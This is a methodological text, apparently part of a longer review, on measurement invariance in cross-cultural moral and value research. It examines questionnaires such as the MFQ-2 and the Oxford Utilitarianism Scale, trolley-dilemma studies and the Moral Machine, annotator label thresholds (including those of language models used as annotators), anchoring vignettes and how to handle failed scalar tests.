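Atari and colleagues used data from several cultures at every stage of building the replacement, the MFQ-2. They wrote 116 statements and asked people how well each one described them or their opinions. They cut the list to 90 after a study in the United States and India, to 71 after another that added Iran, and to 50 after a third in the United States, Ecuador and China. They used a study of 3,902 people in 19 other countries to choose the final 36, six per foundation. Each country's sample had about 205 people and roughly matched its population.

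The content of the scales also changed during this process. The first pool, listed in Atari and colleagues' supplement, had several items on loyalty to family, including one about relatives who do something wrong. None of these is in the final version, whose loyalty items concern countries, communities and sports teams. A high loyalty score is therefore weak evidence of how someone would judge the man who reports his brother to the police, even though an annotator would probably label that story "loyalty".

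The six-factor model had a CFI of 0.896 when fitted with the same structure in all 19 countries. Atari and colleagues call this strong evidence of configural invariance, but the CFI is just below even the lenient limit of 0.90. RMSEA (0.052) and SRMR (0.070) were better. They then used the alignment method and found almost no differences in loadings between countries, but more variation in intercepts.

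| Foundation | Subject of a typical item | Intercepts that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Compassion for people who suffer | 5.3% |
| Proportionality | More money for people who work harder | 11.4% |
| Authority | Obedience to parents | 16.7% |
| Equality | The same income for everyone | 21.9% |
| Loyalty | Defending one's country | 24.6% |
| Purity | Chastity | 39.5% |

Atari and colleagues accept up to 25% of parameters differing, so they consider average scores comparable for every foundation except purity. Under the 20% rule of thumb that Leitgöb and colleagues suggest, equality and loyalty would fail too. If one counts loadings and intercepts together, only 21% of the purity parameters differ, and purity passes the 25% limit.

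The worst purity item compares the human body to a temple. In the pooled data, it was more closely related to authority than to the other purity items. Argentina and Chile contributed most to the problem. Colombians, Mexicans and Peruvians also answered in Spanish, so a faulty translation is unlikely to be the only cause.

Three other problems make the good results less certain. With about 205 people per country, the procedure will miss many moderate differences. Atari and colleagues used the same answers to choose the final items and to test invariance, so the test may make the questionnaire look more invariant than it is. Agreement raises the score on all 36 items, so the test cannot detect a national habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content.

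Comparisons of how the foundations relate to one another are safer, because the loadings are nearly equal. The correlation between equality and proportionality ranged from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. Support for equal incomes was almost unrelated to support for rewarding merit among Belgians, while Emiratis who favoured one tended to favour the other. A habit of agreeing with statements could also explain part of this difference, because it raises correlations.

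### Later tests of the MFQ-2

Most later studies have examined the MFQ-2 within one country. Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025), in *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, analysed the answers of 1,049 trainee teachers at a university in Ghana, who read the items in English. The six-factor model fit well, with a CFI of 0.980. But a single-factor model also passed the usual threshold of 0.95, with a CFI of 0.956, so the high CFI is not strong evidence that Ghanaians distinguish six concerns.

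The theory also sorts the foundations into two broader kinds. "Individualizing" foundations, such as care and equality, protect individuals, while "binding" ones, such as loyalty and authority, hold groups together. In the Ghanaian data, these two factors correlated at 0.97, so they were almost impossible to tell apart. The purity items were again the weakest, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.58.

The questionnaire passed every invariance test between Ghanaian men and women. This supports comparing men and women at that university, but Wild and colleagues did not test whether Ghana can be compared with other countries. They also describe an earlier study that supported the six foundations in Turkey, and another in the United States and Britain that found loyalty split into loyalty to a group and loyalty to a nation. *The Spanish moral foundations questionnaire-2* (Magallares, Frisari and Catena-Fernández,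 2026) reports adequate reliability in four studies, but reliability alone does not make Spanish averages comparable with English ones.

### Utilitarianism in 15 languages

The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measures how far people accept two implications of utilitarianism, the view that the right action is whichever produces the most well-being overall. Five items concern impartial beneficence, or helping strangers as readily as friends. One of these is that people should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it. The other four concern instrumental harm, such as torturing an innocent person to prevent a bomb attack.

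*Structural Validity Evidence for the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale Across 15 Languages* (Oshiro, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 translations of the scale with the English original. Each translation had about 400 to 2,600 participants, and the English version had 6,325.

| Highest level reached in comparison with English | Versions |
|---|---|
| None | Chinese, German, Greek, Hungarian, Polish, Portuguese, Romanian, Serbian |
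| Configural | Russian |
| Metric | French, Italian, Slovak, Spanish, Turkish |
| Scalar | None |

Oshiro and colleagues then applied the alignment method to the six translations that had at least the same structure as the English version. They conclude that the French, Slovak and Spanish versions are comparable with one another, although the Spanish item on political oppression is also flagged in their results.

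Expert reviewers did not predict these results. The project used translation, back-translation and trial readers for nearly all the versions, and a bilingual expert then reviewed each one. The Spanish reviewer marked four of the nine items as problematic, but the Spanish version was among the best. The German reviewer marked none, but the German version failed the first test.

A failed test also did not always mean a large error. Oshiro and colleagues estimated how much of the difference in total scores came from the items themselves. For beneficence, where totals range from 5 to 35, this error was about 5 points in the Chinese version but only 0.5 in the German one, although both had failed. For harm, where totals range from 4 to 28, it was 2 points in the French version and 0.25 in the German one. A researcher who relied on the tests alone, keeping the French version and dropping the German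 one, might therefore keep the version with the larger error. These estimates assume the two-factor structure, which is doubtful for the versions that failed.

### Two broader scales

The World Values Survey asks people whether acts such as cheating on taxes can ever be justified. *Can We Compare Attitudes Towards Crime Around the World?* (2024) tested a three-factor scale based on such questions, the Morally Debatable Behavior Scale, with 59,482 people in 44 countries. It found no invariance across all 44 countries. Six countries in South-east Asia had the same factor structure, and the four Anglophone countries had both the same structure and equal loadings. Intercepts were equal only for the Australasian and North American countries, so invariance can fail even within a region whose countries seem culturally similar.

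*Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups* reports a more favourable result. Moral vitalism is the belief that good and evil are real forces that can influence people. The researchers tested a short scale on 3,202 students and found that the intercepts were not equal across groups. An approximate test, which let three of the five intercepts vary more widely, gave an acceptable fit. The group averages from the rejected and accepted models correlated at 0.99, so the choice of model hardly affected the groups' ranking in this case.

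However, the researchers had dropped the scale's three reverse-worded items because the model did not work in many groups with them included. The remaining five items all affirm the belief, so a national habit of agreeing would inflate both sets of averages alike.

### What researchers can test with a single dilemma

All these tests compare several items, so they do not work for a study that presents only one dilemma. Such a study cannot separate the effect of the wording from what people think, no matter how many people answer.

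Single questions have the same problem. For *The immorality of too much money* (2025), Trager and Atari asked 4,351 people in 20 countries whether it is morally wrong to have too much money. People in richer and more equal countries, such as Belgium and Switzerland, condemned it more. This may reflect a real difference in moral views, but it could also come from translation, because "too much" already suggests excess, and a translation closer to "a great deal" would make the same fortune sound less objectionable. Trager and Atari also found that people who cared more about equality and purity condemned excessive wealth more. Translation is less likely to distort that result, because it comes from comparing people who read the same wording.

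Researchers can show people in each country two versions of a dilemma that differ in one detail, then compare the answers within the country. If a mild local word for "acceptable" raises all ratings by 0.6, the difference between the two versions stays the same. This method fails if the translation affects one version more than the other, as when a harsh verb for "push" changes the ratings of only the version in which someone pushes.

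The direction of such an effect is also easier to compare across countries than its size. Suppose pushing lowers the log-odds of approval by 1 everywhere. In a country where 50% approve of the version without pushing, approval falls to 27%, a drop of 23 percentage points. Where 90% approve of that version, approval falls to 77%, a drop of 13 points. A difference in the threshold for approval, perhaps from a translation, can therefore look like a cultural difference in how much pushing matters.

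Researchers who use at least four dilemmas about the same issue can treat them as items and run the usual invariance tests, after checking that the dilemmas form a scale. In the original English-language research on the Oxford scale, instrumental harm and impartial beneficence correlated at only 0.14, so a set of dilemmas that mixed sacrificing others with helping strangers would probably measure two things. Oshiro and colleagues add that trolley dilemmas mostly measure aversion to instrumental harm, and that a person may lack this aversion because of sadism. A country where more people would sacrifice one person to save five is therefore not necessarily more utilitarian.

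Comprehension needs a separate check in each language. Participants in the data that Oshiro and colleagues used had also answered trolley dilemmas. Oshiro and colleagues excluded people who answered carelessly, found the materials confusing, had technical problems or did not answer in their native language. This left 88% of those who had completed the German version and 55% of those who had completed the Chinese version. Because people were excluded for several reasons, these figures do not show that Chinese participants understood the dilemmas less well. A better check would be to ask everyone a factual question, such as how many people will die if nobody acts, and report the share of correct answers in each language.

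Poor comprehension can imitate a cultural difference. If a share r of participants answer at random, the measured difference between two versions is

measured difference = (1 − r) × true difference

If the true difference were 20 points, researchers would measure 18 points in a country where 10% of respondents answer at random and 14 points in one where 30% do.

### Trolley dilemmas across countries

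The largest test of this kind uses the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by causing one person's death. In 2009 Joshua Greene and colleagues found that Americans judged the sacrifice more harshly when it involved "personal force", meaning that the agent's own muscles move the victim. Pushing a man off a footbridge involves personal force, while dropping him through a trapdoor with a switch does not. Personal force mattered more when the death was the means of saving the others than when it was a side effect.

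Bago, Kovacs and colleagues repeated these experiments in 45 countries, grouped into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters (*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, 2022). Personal force affected judgments in all three clusters. This is good evidence that the effect is widespread, because a translation error could produce it only by affecting one version of the dilemma and not the other, in the same direction in many languages.

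The evidence on intention was less clear. In the Eastern and Southern clusters, Bago and colleagues could not establish whether personal force matters more when the death is a means, and the result depended on which participants they excluded. The pattern may still exist there. It is a difference between two differences, so with equal groups its standard error is about 1.4 times that of either difference. Because the exclusions varied so much by language, they could easily change the estimate of such a small effect.

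Bago and colleagues also found no strong association between individualism or collectivism and people's judgments. Where this finding depends on comparing countries' average answers, it is weaker evidence than the result on personal force.

### The Moral Machine

The best-known cross-cultural data on dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016. Visitors see a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and choose which of two groups it should spare. The site collected about 40 million decisions in ten languages, from 233 countries and territories. Researchers now use the results as a human baseline for language models.

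The characters vary at random in number, age, sex, fitness, social status and other features. The researchers estimated how much each feature changed a group's chance of being spared, so the main results are contrasts within countries, like those in the trolley experiments. In most places, people preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian countries, and the preferences for sparing women and physically fit people were stronger in a cluster that includes much of Latin America.

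Random clicking cannot explain this whole pattern, because it would shrink every contrast in a country by the same proportion. But it could explain some of the links between countries' results and their other characteristics. The project found that people in individualist countries gave more weight to the number of lives saved. Grau and colleagues found in their questionnaire data that careless answering is also related to a country's individualism. If visitors from less individualist countries clicked at random more often, they would seem to care less about the number of lives saved even if their moral views were the same. Researchers could check this by comparing the ratio of two contrasts across countries, such as the effect of numbers divided by the effect of age, because shrinkage that affects both equally cancels out.

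The contrasts also do not show people's reasons. A weaker preference for the young may come from respect for elders, or from a belief that age should not matter when lives are at stake. The contrast for social status also depends on what people in each country associate with the pictured characters, such as a homeless person or an executive.

The results also do not represent national populations, because visitors chose to take part and many were young, male and well educated. Visitors from countries where few people have internet access may differ more from the rest of their population than visitors from rich countries do. The data can support the claim that Japanese visitors gave less weight to youth than French visitors did. Comparing how much the Japanese and the French respect their elders would require representative samples and several questions on the subject, tested for invariance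 between the two languages.

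## Testing whether annotators in different cultures use a label alike

When people label texts, the latent variable is how strongly a text expresses a value such as loyalty. Annotators in one culture may need more evidence than those in another to apply the label, or may distinguish less sharply between strong and weak examples. The two groups may also have different concepts in mind. Each problem leaves a different pattern in the labels, and a difference in the evidence required is the easiest to correct.

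### The label-threshold model

A logistic model can represent how much evidence a group needs and how sharply it distinguishes texts:

log-odds of applying the label = a<sub>g</sub> × (θ<sub>t</sub> − b<sub>g</sub>)

Here θ<sub>t</sub> (theta) is how strongly text t expresses loyalty. The threshold b<sub>g</sub> is the strength at which half of group g's annotators apply the label. The slope a<sub>g</sub>, which corresponds to a loading, is how fast the share applying the label rises as θ<sub>t</sub> increases. Invariance requires the same threshold and slope in every group.

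Suppose a story about a man who lends his brother his savings has a strength of 0.5. Two groups have the same slope, 1.5, but their thresholds are 0 and 0.8. The log-odds are 1.5 × (0.5 − 0) = 0.75 in the first group and 1.5 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.45 in the second, so 68% of the first group and 39% of the second apply the label. Both groups would still rank any set of texts in the same order.

Majority voting widens the gap. If three annotators from each group label the story, the majority chooses "loyalty" 76% of the time in the first group and 34% in the second. In a large collection where strength has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, individual annotators in the first group would apply the label to 50% of texts on average, and those in the second to 30%. Someone who compared these rates might conclude that loyalty appears less often in the second culture's texts, even if both groups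 had read the same texts.

A lower slope has a different effect from a higher threshold. The table compares the first group with one group with a higher threshold and another with a lower slope.

| Strength of text | Slope 1.5, threshold 0 | Slope 1.5, threshold 0.8 | Slope 0.5, threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5% | 1% | 27% |
| 0 | 50% | 23% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 39% | 56% |
| 2 | 95% | 86% | 73% |

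A group with a higher threshold applies the label less often to every text. A group with a lower slope applies it less often to strong examples and more often to weak ones, so it can use the label as often overall as the first group but on different texts. Researchers can correct for a threshold difference by shifting the whole scale, but the correction for a slope difference depends on the text.

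If the groups have different concepts, they will also rank the texts differently. Annotators who associate loyalty mainly with one's country may agree with the first group about a soldier who refuses to desert but disagree about the man who lends his savings. No change of threshold or slope will make their labels agree. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, from the ratings that developers use to train language models. "Helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Asking the same people again will not reveal this difference, because each can apply their own meaning consistently.

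Two groups may also understand a label differently if they pair it with different labels. For example, one group may often add "care" to texts about loyalty, while the other adds "authority". Raw counts of these pairs are misleading because a group with a high threshold for "loyalty" will have fewer texts with any pair that includes it. A tetrachoric correlation is a better measure because it estimates how closely the underlying strengths of the two labels are related, allowing for how often annotators use each one.

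Researchers have already applied such models to hate speech. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) puts comments, survey questions and annotators on one scale, so that a comment's score does not depend on whether strict or lenient people read it. A Rasch model gives all annotators the same slope, so it corrects only for differences in their thresholds. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) used multigroup factor analysis and found that annotators' age and personality affected how they answered questions about hateful content. Neither study compared cultures, but the same methods would work with annotators from different countries.

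### Two annotators with different thresholds

For *Lessons Without Borders?*, people in 14 language groups read summaries of 14 novels and wrote morals for them. Three people per language wrote a moral for each novel, giving 588 in total. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then marked which of Schwartz's ten values each moral expressed. The disagreements described here are therefore between the two models, not between cultures, but they show what a difference in thresholds looks like in real labels.

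The models agreed on 85.3% of their yes/no decisions, but Gemini applied the labels much more freely. It left only 4.8% of the human-written morals without a value label, compared with 35.9% for GPT-4o.

| Value | Share labelled by GPT-4o | Share labelled by Gemini | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 17.3% | 65.1% | 2.19 |
| Conformity | 6.8% | 24.3% | 1.48 |
| Self-direction | 16.2% | 42.0% | 1.32 |
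| Universalism | 13.9% | 25.5% | 0.75 |

A project that used GPT-4o for one language and Gemini for another could mistake a difference between the models for a very large cultural difference in concern for security. Treating Gemini as more lenient overall would not fix this, because the difference between the models varies by value, so each label needs its own threshold for each annotator or group.

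The study attributes the disagreements mainly to thresholds, noting that the two models used the ten values in a similar order of frequency (rank correlation 0.867) and often disagreed about morals near the boundary of a category. For example, Gemini but not GPT-4o applied the benevolence label to the moral that seeking uncomfortable truths is necessary to heal old wounds.

The similar order of frequency is weaker evidence than it seems, because two annotators can use "security" equally often but apply it to different texts. Different thresholds also cannot fully explain how the two models use this label. The models also annotated morals written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o found security in 44.9% of these and 17.3% of the human ones, while Gemini found it in 73.0% and 65.1%. If only the thresholds differed, the gap between the two sets of morals should be about the same in log-odds for both annotators,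 but it is 1.36 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Gemini. The two models probably also differ in slope or in what they count as security.

### Shared texts and bilingual annotators

To compare cultures in the same way, researchers need annotators in each culture to label the same anchor texts. If each group labels only texts from its own country, researchers can't tell whether a group rarely uses the loyalty label because its threshold is high or because its texts lack loyalty. The anchors should include texts originally written in each language, so that no group reads only translations.

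Borderline texts are the most useful for detecting a difference in thresholds. In the first table, the difference produces a gap of 27 percentage points for a text of strength 0 but only 9 for one of strength 2. Teams often choose clear examples for their test sets because annotators agree on them, but this choice makes a difference in thresholds harder to see.

Each text also needs many annotators. Researchers need about 45 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 68% and 39% on one text. If they test 30 texts and correct for the number of tests, they need about 90 per group. The hate speech collection described in *Rating the Raters* (2026) has more than 200 annotations for each of its 70 reference comments, so collecting this many is possible.

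A gap on the shared texts may still come from the translation. Suppose the translator weakened every story by 0.8. Annotators who read the translation with a threshold of 0 would produce the same labels as annotators who read the original with a threshold of 0.8. Bilingual annotators can help by labeling both versions of each text, a few weeks apart and in random order, with the label definitions in the same language each time. If they apply "loyalty" less often to the translations, the translator probably weakened the texts. If they treat both versions alike while the monolingual groups differ, the definitions or the annotators' cultures are more likely causes, though bilinguals may not represent other speakers well.

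Researchers also need to know how much labels vary when the language stays the same. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a paper on tests for social bias in language models, reports finding no earlier cross-language study that measured this. For value labels, researchers can split each culture's annotators into two random halves and compare the halves the same way they compare the cultures. A difference between cultures is evidence about culture only if it is clearly larger than the difference between halves.

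Cohen's or Fleiss' kappa is a poor substitute for this comparison. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so it can be low even when annotators usually agree, if nearly all their answers fall into one category. Thellmann and colleagues asked three annotators per language whether exam questions required local knowledge. The Danish annotators were unanimous on 84% of the questions, but their kappa was only 0.25 because almost every answer was yes. A low kappa in one language therefore does not mean its speakers find the label harder to apply.

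### Which labels replace which

When annotators choose a single label per text, a confusion matrix shows which categories two groups separate differently. Each row is a label chosen by the majority of the first group, and each column is a label chosen by the majority of the second. Suppose the second group labels 10% of the first group's "tradition" texts as "conformity", and 10% of the first group's "conformity" texts as "tradition". The boundary between the two labels is then blurred, but neither group favours one side. If the figures are 25% and 2%, the second group counts as conformity many texts that the first counts as tradition, but rarely does the reverse.

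*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* contains such an analysis for Russian, but it compares 20 language models with a reference label rather than comparing groups of people. Two other models had agreed on the reference label for each of the 1,000 texts. Twelve human annotators checked these labels, two per text.

| Reference label and the label it was confused with | Share of texts | Share in the reverse direction |
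|---|---|---|
| Universalism, labelled benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation, labelled hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity, labelled security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition, labelled conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

About half of the models' errors (50.9%) confused neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle, compared with 24.4% expected from how often each model used each label. The models confused stimulation and hedonism in both directions, while the other three confusions in the table went mostly one way. In many of the texts they labelled benevolence instead of universalism, the models treated concern for everyone as care for particular people.

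Some individual models were far more extreme. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism. All the models labelled the same texts in the same language, so a difference like this between two countries' annotators would not by itself show that one country cares more about excitement.

One-way confusions also change the totals. Across the 20 models, the share of texts assigned to openness to change was 4.9 percentage points too high, and the share assigned to conservation was 3.0 points too low. Cultural comparisons often concern these two groups of values. Two sets of annotators with different labeling habits could produce a gap of this size from identical texts.

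The paired Russian annotators disagreed on 37.6% of the texts, which is the baseline for comparisons between cultures. The researchers kept only texts on which the two models agreed, then picked the highest-scoring ones for each value. This selection favours clear examples, so annotators would probably disagree more often on ordinary texts. When the two annotators agreed, they chose the reference label in all but 13 of 624 cases.

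### Recovering the circle from the labels

If annotators can assign several values to a text, researchers can check whether the labels form Schwartz's circle. They calculate how often each pair of values occurs together and map the values with multidimensional scaling, as Schwartz and Cieciuch did with survey answers. They then rotate the map to match an ideal circle as closely as possible, a step called Procrustes rotation, and measure the match with a congruence coefficient. *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data* (Milkova and Rudnev, 2026) describes this method and treats a coefficient above 0.9 as excellent.

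To compare cultures, researchers should have each group label the same texts, then compare the groups' maps with each other as well as with the ideal circle. Otherwise the topics can affect the result. For example, achievement and conformity may often occur together in articles about schools, whatever annotators think the two labels mean. Shuffling the labels can also show how high the coefficient gets by chance. Even identical maps do not show that the thresholds are equal, for much the same reason that a stable circle in the surveys does not make national averages comparable.

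Distance on the circle also measures how serious a disagreement is. Milkova and Rudnev place each annotation at the average position of its values on a circle with a diameter of 1. Neighbouring values, such as tradition and conformity, are 0.31 apart, and opposites are 1 apart. GPT-4's labels were on average 0.40 from those of human experts, not much more than the distance between neighbours, but for about 20% of posts the distance was more than 0.60.

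Some of these larger disagreements suggest that the experts and GPT-4 applied different concepts. When people wrote that they wanted to be healthy, the experts labeled this a conservation value, linked to fear of illness. GPT-4 assigned such posts to openness to change, perhaps because it associated health with fitness and self-improvement. Annotators from two cultures could easily disagree in the same way, and researchers would find out only by reading the posts whose labels were far apart.

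In a second study of Russian-language annotation, *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts*, Milkova and Rudnev (2026) compare models, prompts and instruction languages. In addition to the usual accuracy scores, they examine how values relate to one another and what kinds of errors occur, and they find that models differ in how they interpret values. Multilingual projects that use models as annotators would benefit from the same checks in each language.

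### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers can measure people's thresholds directly with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of fictional people that respondents rate on the same scale as they rate themselves. Since everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in the ratings show how people use the scale. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) introduced the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, with a question about how much say people have in what their government does.

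King and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in government. The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexicans, although Mexico had recently voted out its ruling party in a free election. Respondents also rated how much say the people in five short vignettes had, each of whom lacked clean drinking water. One of these people, Moses, could not vote, thought no one in the government cared and suffered in silence. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. When the researchers placed each respondent's answer relative to that respondent's ratings of the vignettes, Mexico ranked above China.

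The same method can work for labels if annotators rate from 1 to 5 how strongly a text expresses a value. Suppose a team writes three anchors. In the weakest, a man helps his brother move house. In the next, he lends his brother his savings, and in the strongest he goes to prison rather than testify against him. Annotator A rates the anchors 2, 3 and 5, and rates a news story 4. Annotator B rates the anchors 1, 2 and 4, and rates the same story 3. Their ratings of the story differ by a point, but both annotators place it between the second and third anchors.

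In the simplest version, this position replaces the rating. A text below the weakest anchor gets 1, one equal to it gets 2, one between the first and second gets 3, and so on up to 7. If someone gives two anchors the same rating, the position of a text may be uncertain, so the anchors need to be far enough apart. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* provides methods for choosing them. King and colleagues also developed a statistical version in which thresholds depend on respondents' characteristics, such as country and age. Only some respondents then have to rate the vignettes.

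The method depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people use the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for whatever the researchers want to measure. This is a strong assumption in surveys, because people may judge themselves by a different standard than they apply to others. It is more plausible for labels, since the vignettes and the texts being labeled are both about other people. It could still fail if annotators judge short invented stories more generously than long news articles.

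The second assumption, vignette equivalence, is that everyone perceives the value as equally strong in a given vignette, apart from random error. For value labels, this assumption is harder to meet than the first. Annotators in one culture may see the man who goes to prison as a perfect example of loyalty, while those in another see mainly an obstruction of justice. Using the vignette to correct ratings would then introduce this difference in concepts into every corrected rating.

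*Slipping Anchor?* (2011) proposes tests of both assumptions, vignette equivalence and response consistency. Vignette equivalence does not hold if the perceived distance between two vignettes varies systematically between groups. To test response consistency, researchers need objective measures of what people are rating, such as tests of memory or physical ability. Both assumptions failed for older English people's reports on their cognitive and physical functioning, although a weaker test did not reject response consistency. Researchers comparing several countries should not take these assumptions for granted, since they can fail within one country.

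The test of vignette equivalence also works for labels, but it can't detect when translation makes all three anchors seem weaker by the same amount, because the distances between them stay the same. This is another reason to have bilingual annotators check the anchors.

There is no objective measure of loyalty in a text, so researchers must test response consistency another way. They can ask annotators directly whether the news story or the anchor expresses more loyalty, then check whether the answers match the ratings. In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024), annotators ranked groups of three sentences by how strongly they expressed a value. Ranking does not depend on an annotator's threshold for applying a label. If annotators in two cultures rank texts alike but apply a label at different rates, a difference in threshold is the likely cause. If they rank the texts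 differently, the concept probably differs or the translation has changed some of the texts more than others.

The instructions also have to match across languages. Under that study's guidelines, a sentence can express a value by violating it, so "I never went to church" counts as expressing tradition. A team that leaves out this rule in one language will get fewer tradition labels in that language.

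### What existing datasets permit

No one appears to have published an invariance test of the labels in a multilingual value dataset. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), which looks for questions that work differently across language versions of a benchmark of model knowledge, likewise reports finding no earlier systematic use of invariance methods on such benchmarks.

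The UniMoral dataset comes closest to a suitable design, but it has only three annotators per dilemma in each language. With two groups of three, an estimate of the gap between 68% and 39% has a standard error of about 39 percentage points, which is larger than the 29-point gap.

Three annotators per text can be enough to estimate a group's average threshold over many texts, provided the group includes many different annotators. With 100 shared texts, the difference between two groups' thresholds would then have a standard error of roughly 0.15, so researchers could easily detect a difference of 0.8. If the same three people in each group label every text, and thresholds within a culture have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error rises to about 0.5 because the result depends heavily on which three people took part.

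UniMoral has enough annotators for such an estimate. In the longer of its two studies, each person judged seven dilemmas, which implies about 83 annotators per language. They rated how much politeness, emotions, laws and other factors influenced their decisions. Researchers could use these ratings to test whether the language groups use the scale differently. They could not tell from this test whether a difference came from the translations or from the annotators.

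Kumar and Jurgens also compare the groups' scores on the MFQ-2 and report that Arabic speakers care more about purity. This is one of the riskiest comparisons, because purity was the questionnaire's least invariant foundation.

Other datasets lack different parts of the design:

| Dataset | Useful feature | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| UniMoral | Same dilemmas in six languages | Enough annotators per dilemma; groups that read the same version |
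| ValueEval'24 | Annotators read texts in nine original languages | Texts shared between languages |
| *Lessons Without Borders?* | Same 14 stories in 14 languages | Human value labels |
| *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* | Two human labels for every text | A second language |
| Histoires Morales | French judgments of norms from an English dataset | More than four annotators; a matching American panel |

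The results in *Histoires Morales* suggest where to look for differences. At least three of the four French annotators rejected the English dataset's judgment for 4.2% of the immoral actions but only 1% of the moral ones, and they split evenly on another 7.2% of the immoral actions. A future study could include more of these actions among its shared texts.

Combining datasets from separate projects is a poor substitute for a shared design because the projects may instruct annotators differently. *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024) trained annotators of Chinese social media posts to focus on explicit moral language and avoid guessing what a post's author meant, which raises the threshold for applying a label. If an English project encouraged annotators to look for implied values, the English posts would appear more moralised even if both sets expressed the same values equally strongly.

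Classifiers trained on the labels have thresholds too. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, changing only the probability threshold at which a model assigns a value raised its macro-F1 score from 0.282 to 0.315. Developers who use one threshold for several languages should check whether it produces similar rates of missed labels and false alarms in each.

A proper test would not be very expensive. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 people in the United States each rated 30 social media posts on Schwartz's 19 values, and were paid $15 for about an hour's work. At that rate, 90 people in each culture could label the same 30 texts for about $1,350 per culture, plus recruitment and translation. Epstein and colleagues had only about six ratings per post because they spread their annotators over 5,211 posts. They also saved time by asking about a specific value,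 such as tradition, only if the annotator had marked the broader category it belongs to. A study across cultures should ask about every value directly, because annotators from a culture with a high threshold for marking the broader category would never reach the questions about the specific values.

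## Deciding which comparisons survive a failed test

Most of the value and moral questionnaires described so far fail the scalar test when many countries are compared. Researchers who already have the data must then decide what they can still report. That depends on why the test failed and what they wanted to claim.

An invented example shows what each option does. Countries A to E run from poorest to richest in equal steps, and people in each rate three statements about independence from 1 to 6. Two, on making one's own decisions and forming one's own opinions, measure concern for independence the same way in every country. The third is about choosing one's own work. At the same level of concern for independence, people in richer countries agree with it more, perhaps because they have more jobs to choose from, so its intercept rises by 0.6 points with each step in wealth.

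| Country | Average on each of the first two statements | Average on the work statement | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (poorest) | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| B | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| C | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| D | 3.6 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| E (richest) | 4.2 | 5.4 | 4.6 |

The first two statements give each country's true average, which is uncorrelated with wealth. The average of all three correlates with wealth at 0.65 and ranks country E first instead of C. Researchers with real data would see the same figures without knowing which statements to trust.

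### What each option costs

Dropping the work statement gives the right ranking here, but the scale no longer covers work, and two statements measure each person less reliably than three. Freeing the statement's intercept instead keeps it in the model, so it still helps measure how people within a country differ. But with many countries, researchers may free different statements in different countries. The comparison of A with B then uses different statements from the comparison of A with C.

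Another option is to compare fewer countries. Sokolov tried this in *The Index of Emancipative Values* with the "choice" questions on divorce, abortion and homosexuality, which had failed an approximate test in two waves of the World Values Survey. Freeing the homosexuality item was enough in one wave. In the other, the model fit only after Sokolov removed Algeria, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. A study of sexual freedoms without these four countries cannot show how they differ from the rest, which may be what readers want to know. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, warns that omitting countries to improve the fit can amount to tailoring the data to the theory. Omitting countries would not help in the example anyway, because the work statement has a different intercept in every country.

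Hofstede restricted which people he compared rather than which countries. *Clusters of cultures* describes how he surveyed IBM employees and argued that workers with such similar backgrounds could differ only in culture. Matching people removes some differences between samples, but it doesn't fix badly translated items.

Instead of comparing averages, researchers can also compare associations within countries, such as whether younger people care more about independence. The shift in the work statement adds the same amount to everyone's score in a country, so it cancels out. Correlating national averages with national wealth still requires scalar invariance, because it compares averages across countries. And if richer people within a country agree more readily with the work statement, this will distort the correlation with income there, even if the loadings are equal.

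Reporting bounds is more honest than choosing one corrected figure. Country C scores 0.8 to 1.4 points higher than B on every statement, so C ranks above B however researchers weight the statements. E scores 0.2 points lower than C on two statements and 1.0 higher on the third, so their order depends on the weights. Only five of the ten country pairs have the same order on all three statements.

Educational testers measure the same uncertainty with a linking error, which treats the items as a sample of those they could have used. By this method, E leads C by 0.2 points with a standard error of 0.4, and C leads B by 1.0 with a standard error of 0.2. These estimates are rough because they rest on only three items. Neither method accounts for a bias that all the items share, and both leave many comparisons undecided.

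The most informative option is to model the cause. Researchers could measure how many kinds of job are open to people in each country and use this to predict the intercept of the work statement. They would need many more than five countries, a good guess about the cause, and some items unaffected by it. Leitgöb, Kley and colleagues recommend stating such assumptions in causal diagrams. Adjusting the total score for wealth is no substitute, because it would also remove any real relation between wealth and concern for independence. It gives the right ranking here only because wealth and true concern for independence are unrelated.

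It is best to decide which options are acceptable before seeing the ranking. *Life satisfaction in three Namibian cultures* first looked for a model that worked within each group, and allowed for trimming the scale or giving up some comparisons.

### Welzel's case against the tests

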